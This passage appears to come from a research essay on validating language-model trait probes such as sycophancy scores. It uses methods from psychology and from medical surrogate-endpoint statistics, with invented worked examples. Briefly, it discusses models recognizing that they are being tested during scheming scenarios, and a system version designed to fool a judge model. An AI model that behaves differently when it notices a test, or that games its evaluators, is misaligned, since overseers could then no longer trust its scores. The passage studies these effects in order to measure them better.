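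The last column shows that a model can recognize a test when asked about it, even if it doesn't think about this much while answering. GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight on exam questions but did so in most of the scheming scenarios. None of these tests used multiple-choice trait items, which look like exam questions but cover the same subjects as the scheming scenarios, so the table doesn't show whether models would reason about oversight rarely or often on those items.

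Scoring by logits makes it harder to tell whether a model notices that it is being tested, because the model writes no reasoning that could mention it. A low rate of stated awareness on such a probe would therefore not show that the model was unaware. Researchers could instead ask the model separately whether each item looks like a test, or add a line about testing to both the item and a matching conversation and compare how much each score changes.

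## How to validate a multiple-choice trait measure

A model's trait score can change for many reasons that don't affect how it treats its users, such as the model noticing that it is being tested. Psychologists have long had a similar problem because they can't observe anxiety or honesty directly, and medical researchers have it when they judge a drug by a lab result instead of survival. Both fields have developed ways to check convenient measures, and these methods can be adapted to language models.

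### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that researchers assume is reflected in test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct. A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read five kilos too high.

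Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure academic ambition or a tendency to be anxious. If it measures ambition, the scores should correlate less with sweating over a threat to the student's income. Researchers can check this, and each result that fits only one explanation counts against the other.

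A high score on a sycophancy probe might likewise reflect a tendency to side with users, or a habit of choosing the option that begins with "I agree". To tell these apart, a researcher can reword half the items so that the sycophantic answer begins with "I disagree". If the score drops sharply on those items, the habit explains the high score better than a tendency to side with users does.

Cronbach and Meehl also suggested retesting people after a deliberate intervention. Suppose coaching raises a pupil's score on an intelligence test. If the pupil's schoolwork also improves, this supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of it. Whether the improvement extends to schoolwork is a question of transfer.

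Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, and warned against simply declaring it valid. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed this advice, so a popular questionnaire borrowed from psychology may not be well validated.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Scores on two sycophancy tests may correlate because both tests measure sycophancy or because the same answering habit raises both scores, so the correlation is hard to interpret by itself. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

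Suppose researchers measure sycophancy and caution in many models, using both multiple choice and free text. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, apply the same idea to language models by treating an observed result as the sum of three parts:

score = trait + method + random error

In this invented example, the trait accounts for 60% of the variation in each score, the format for 20% and random error for 20%. The two traits are unrelated, and so are the two format effects. This would give the following correlations, with each measure's reliability in parentheses.

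| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Caution, multiple choice | Sycophancy, free text | Caution, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Caution, multiple choice | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Sycophancy, free text | 0.60 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Caution, free text | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

Scores for the same trait in different formats correlate at 0.60, which shows the trait signal. The format effect appears in the correlations of 0.20 between different traits measured in the same format.

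Now suppose the format accounts for 60% of the variation and the trait for only 20%. Every 0.60 in the table would become 0.20, and vice versa. A model's multiple-choice sycophancy score would then be a better guide to its multiple-choice caution score than to its sycophancy in free text. The reliabilities would still be 0.80, so repeating the probe wouldn't reveal the problem.

Campbell and Fiske looked for four things in such a table:

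1. Scores for the same trait in different formats should correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits in different formats.
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different traits in the same format.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever formats the researchers use. This takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one relationship.

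Trait tests often do poorly when validated. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of the same trait. The classmates probably recorded a general impression of each child.

### The matrix applied to user simulators

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the first three criteria to user simulators, which are language models instructed to play a particular person. The researchers had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, such as Sheldon Cooper. They measured six aspects of personality in three formats: a self-rating questionnaire, 30 situations with fixed options, and 18 open-ended questions scored by a judge model.

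They also described each persona in five ways, from raw dialogue to an explicit statement of its traits. Each of the 20 combinations of model and description type allowed 18 tests, one for each aspect of personality and pair of formats, for a total of 360.

| Criterion | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Correlation across formats is above zero | 99% |
| It exceeds correlations between different traits in different formats | 79% |
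| It exceeds correlations between different traits in the same format | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

On two further sets of personas, drawn from real chatbot conversations, 75% and 63% of tests passed all three criteria. A researcher who checked only for a positive correlation would have approved almost all the tests, although about a third failed at least one criterion.

Most of the failures were in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. Creative imagination met the second criterion in only 33% of its tests and the third in 18%, so a questionnaire can have a good average even when one of its scales doesn't work.

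These results also bear on transfer, although the study wasn't designed to test it. Each persona is a prompt given to the same model, so the correlations are the same for the scores as for their changes from that model's score without a persona. The average correlation across formats was 0.73, so prompts that moved a trait score further in one format generally did so in the others. This is encouraging for persona prompts, but the personas differ far more than two versions of a commercial assistant usually do, and some prompts named the traits outright. Steering and training could also give different results. Zhang and colleagues rescored the open-ended answers with two more judge models and got similar results, but they didn't check any of the judges against people.

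### What medicine learned about substitute measures

A measure that passes all of Campbell and Fiske's criteria across models might still fail when researchers use it to judge interventions, because agreement across models doesn't establish that the measure transfers to that use.

Medical researchers call a substitute measure a surrogate endpoint. A well-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Some heart attack survivors have frequent irregular heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death, so it seemed likely that suppressing them would save lives. The trial first gave patients one of three drugs, and 75% had fewer irregular beats. It then randomly assigned those patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

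The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they had improved the surrogate in every patient assigned to them.

In the same year, Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) set out a strict definition of a surrogate. Its central requirement is that the surrogate should capture the whole effect of the treatment on the true outcome. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then

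P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's forecast of the outcome. For language models, the surrogate S is the multiple-choice score, the outcome T is behavior in free text, and the treatment Z is whether the developer applied the intervention.

Suppose that an unaltered model's free-text sycophancy rate is always 20 percentage points below its multiple-choice score, so a model that scores 60% is sycophantic in 40% of its written replies. An intervention then raises another model's multiple-choice score from 40% to 60% but leaves its free-text rate at 20%. The multiple-choice probe fails Prentice's criterion because the two models now have the same score but different free-text rates, and only the intervention explains the difference.

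The criterion is hard to apply. Researchers usually check it by adjusting for the surrogate and testing whether the treatment still has a statistically significant effect on the outcome. A small study may find no significant effect only because it has too little data, which makes a poor surrogate look perfect.

Later statisticians therefore distinguished individual-level surrogacy, where patients with better surrogate results tend to have better outcomes, from trial-level surrogacy, where treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with breast cancer. Patients whose tumors disappeared before surgery had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients. But across 12 trials, a treatment's effect on how often tumors disappeared explained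 only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events (R² = 0.03).

Other surrogates work. In another type of breast cancer treatment, effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate can predict outcomes but fail to predict treatment effects, and each has a parallel in language models. Another variable can affect both measures, as when larger models do better in both formats. The treatment can also affect the outcome by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate. For example, fine-tuning could make a model write longer replies, which have more room for flattery. Finally, doctors may treat a patient more aggressively after a poor surrogate result. A developer might likewise give extra training to a model with a bad score, so that it ends up behaving as well as one with a good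 score.

### A regression test for language models

The medical method carries over fairly directly, with interventions in place of trials. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) also applies trial-level surrogacy to the evaluation of language models. A test of a multiple-choice sycophancy probe could have these steps:

1. Write items in pairs, with the same content in both formats. Dana's question about typical rents would appear once with the mean and the median as options and once as an open question.
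2. Choose at least 20 interventions of different kinds, including prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning. Some should reduce sycophancy, some should increase it and some should do nothing.
3. Apply each one to the same starting model, then measure the altered model in both formats before changing anything else.
4. Subtract the starting model's scores. Each intervention now has a multiple-choice change, x, and a free-text change, y.
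5. Fit the line y = a + bx, giving more weight to interventions with more data.
6. Leave out one intervention at a time, refit the line and predict the free-text change for the one left out. Then do the same with whole kinds of intervention, such as all the steering vectors.

The slope b is the expected change in the free-text score for each one-point change in the multiple-choice score. The intercept a is the expected change in the free-text score when the multiple-choice score stays the same, and it should be close to zero.

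The invented figures below show the idea with fewer interventions than a real test would need. Changes are in percentage points, and negative numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Intervention | Multiple-choice change | Free-text change | Line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for accuracy | −20 | −11 | −12 |
| Prompt asking for short answers | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| Prompt asking for encouragement | +15 | +10 | +9 |
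| Steering vector subtracted | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Steering vector added | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| Fine-tuning on frank advice | −10 | −8 | −6 |
| Fine-tuning on flattering advice | +20 | +13 | +12 |
| Fine-tuning on gardening articles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left out: fine-tuning on answer letters | −25 | −1 | −15 |

A line fitted to the first eight interventions has a slope of 0.6, an intercept of 0 and an R² of 0.97. A developer could reasonably use it to predict the effect of another prompt. For the ninth intervention, which trains the model only on which letter to choose, the line predicts a fall of 15 points in free text (with a 95% prediction interval from about 10 to 20), but the actual fall is 1 point.

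Including the ninth intervention in the fit would partly hide this failure. R² would still be 0.72, which counts as "good" on the scale used in *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*. Developers should therefore also check the predictions for each kind of intervention. R² also tends to be higher when the test includes very large changes in both directions, so it may not show how well the measure predicts the small improvements developers usually make.

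The line also shows how large a multiple-choice change must be to predict a change in free text with confidence. Medical statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. In the example, it is about 7 points. A fall of 5 points predicts a 3-point fall in free text, but the prediction interval includes zero, so the developer couldn't be confident of any improvement.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the slope and its uncertainty, the strength of the association, and either the threshold or the prediction intervals. It also describes a review of cancer surrogates in which the treatment effect on only 23% of the surrogates correlated strongly (0.85 or more) with the effect on survival. Developers have little reason to assume that an untested probe will do better.

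A probe that passes would need retesting as models change, because a relationship measured in last year's models could weaken, especially if developers have changed how they train them. A similar weakening appeared in trials of drugs for advanced colorectal cancer. The effect of older drugs on how long the disease stayed under control explained 98% of the variation in their effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments became available, the figure was 46%.

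### How many replies the test needs

The regression needs reasonably precise free-text changes, and precision is expensive when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 5% of ordinary replies and an intervention reduces this to 3%. The approximate number of replies needed in each arm (before and after) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change of this size, to 80%. With rates of 5% and 3%, n is about 1,500 replies per arm. A fall from 60% to 40% needs only about 94.

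Twenty interventions and one shared starting model would therefore require about 31,500 written replies, each scored by a judge. Panickssery and colleagues used 50 replies per condition in their steering experiments. With 50 replies, a fall in sycophancy from 5% to 3% is a change from two or three sycophantic replies to one or two, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The formula also assumes that the replies are independent. If researchers collect 30 replies to each of 50 prompts, replies to the same prompt will tend to be similar. With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, the effective sample size is

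1,500 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 385

Writing more prompts is usually better than collecting more replies to the same ones. Using the same prompts before and after also helps, since a prompt that elicits flattery will tend to do so both times.

Researchers can test fewer replies by using difficult prompts on which sycophancy is common, but the result may not predict the change in ordinary use. They can also rate how sycophantic each reply is instead of marking it yes or no, because a rating usually gives more information.

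Researchers don't need to sample answers to a multiple-choice item repeatedly, because a logit score gives the exact probability of each answer. But even if they measure the change in multiple-choice scores precisely, noise in the free-text scores still makes it harder to estimate how the two changes are related.

The number of interventions also matters. The 12 trials in the breast cancer analysis were enough to show that tumor disappearance was a poor surrogate, since the confidence interval for R² ran from 0 to 0.25. In the more successful case, with 11 treatment comparisons, the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.00. About a dozen interventions may be enough to tell a useless probe from a good one, but not a fairly good probe from an excellent one.

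### Controls

A change in both formats can still have a cause other than the trait. Each control below tests one alternative explanation.

| Control | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the order and letters of the options | The intervention changed a preference for a letter or position |
| Steer with random vectors, and with vectors built from shuffled trait labels | Any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect |
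| Train on multiple-choice questions about unrelated subjects | The model only became more used to the format |
| Train on the same subject with the opposite behavior | The subject matter, or the extra training itself, caused the change |
| Run the probe and the free-text test in fresh sessions | Answering the probe changed the later replies |
| Compare the judge model with human raters | The intervention changed a style that the judge prefers |

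Researchers should run the steering and training controls in both formats, which Raj did not do with his random vectors.

Training a model on the multiple-choice format alone is equivalent to the coaching that Cronbach and Meehl discuss. A researcher could train a model on thousands of multiple-choice geography questions, with the correct letters evenly balanced. If the model's sycophancy score then falls by 8 points but its free-text answers are as sycophantic as before, an 8-point fall after other multiple-choice training is weak evidence that a model has become less sycophantic.

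The control with opposite content was useful in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, but researchers should also train a version of the model on an unrelated subject, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the extra training.

The human check should cover replies from both before and after the intervention. Suppose 50% of replies are sycophantic in both cases. If the judge misses a fifth of them before the intervention, the measured rate is 40%. If the intervention makes flattery more subtle and the judge then misses two-fifths, the measured rate is 30%. The developer would see a 10-point improvement even though the true rate had not changed. Checking the judge only on the original model's replies would not reveal this error.

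### When a cheap probe is enough

Many developers would object that they can't run a test this large for every change and use multiple choice only to decide which changes deserve a closer look. This is a good argument for cheap probes. A screening test can make many mistakes and still save money, because a free-text test will catch the bad methods that pass the screen.

Rejecting a good method is a more serious mistake than passing a bad one, since nobody will test the rejected method again. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate methods, 10 of which reduce sycophancy in free text. A probe passes 9 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. The developer then runs 36 free-text tests instead of 100 and loses one good method. If the probe passed only 3 of the 10 good methods, running fewer tests would probably not be worth losing the other 7. Developers can estimate how many good methods a probe rejects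 by occasionally running free-text tests on a random sample of the methods it rejected.

Screening also works much better if nobody trains a model to do well on the probe. Once developers optimize for the score, the top-scoring methods will increasingly be ones that exploit the format. Even without such training, choosing the best of 100 scores is riskier than discarding the worst half, because the best score is more likely to result from luck or a quirk of the probe. Using several different benchmarks reduces this risk, as it did in the experiments with automated researchers.

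Developers can also combine a cheap measure with a small number of more expensive measurements. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) scored every reply with a cheap judge model and obtained more expensive, trusted scores for a small share of them. They used the replies with both scores to convert the cheap scores into estimates of the trusted ones. For each new version of a system, they checked a small sample of trusted scores to see whether the conversion still worked.

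They tested this on five versions of a system and 4,961 prompts. With trusted scores for only 5% of the replies, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time and cost 14 times less than getting trusted scores for every reply. The check also caught a version designed to fool the judge. Without the conversion, the confidence intervals around the cheap scores never contained the true value. Their cheap measure was a judge's rating of free text, so these figures don't show how well the method would work with multiple-choice scores, but the procedure could be the same.

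In the invented example, such a check would probably have caught the training on answer letters. If the starting model was sycophantic in 40% of its free-text replies, the line predicted a fall to 25%, but the real rate after training was 39%. A sample of 100 replies would usually show that the prediction was wrong. Detecting a large failure therefore takes far fewer replies than measuring a small improvement.

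Trait probes are least useful for a new kind of intervention. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) makes this point about using language models in place of human participants in experiments. Researchers can't know in advance whether the models will respond to a truly new treatment as people would, although that is when using models would save the most work. Similarly, if a developer validates a trait probe on prompts and then invents a new training method, the first few models trained that way need a full free-text test, whatever their multiple-choice scores.
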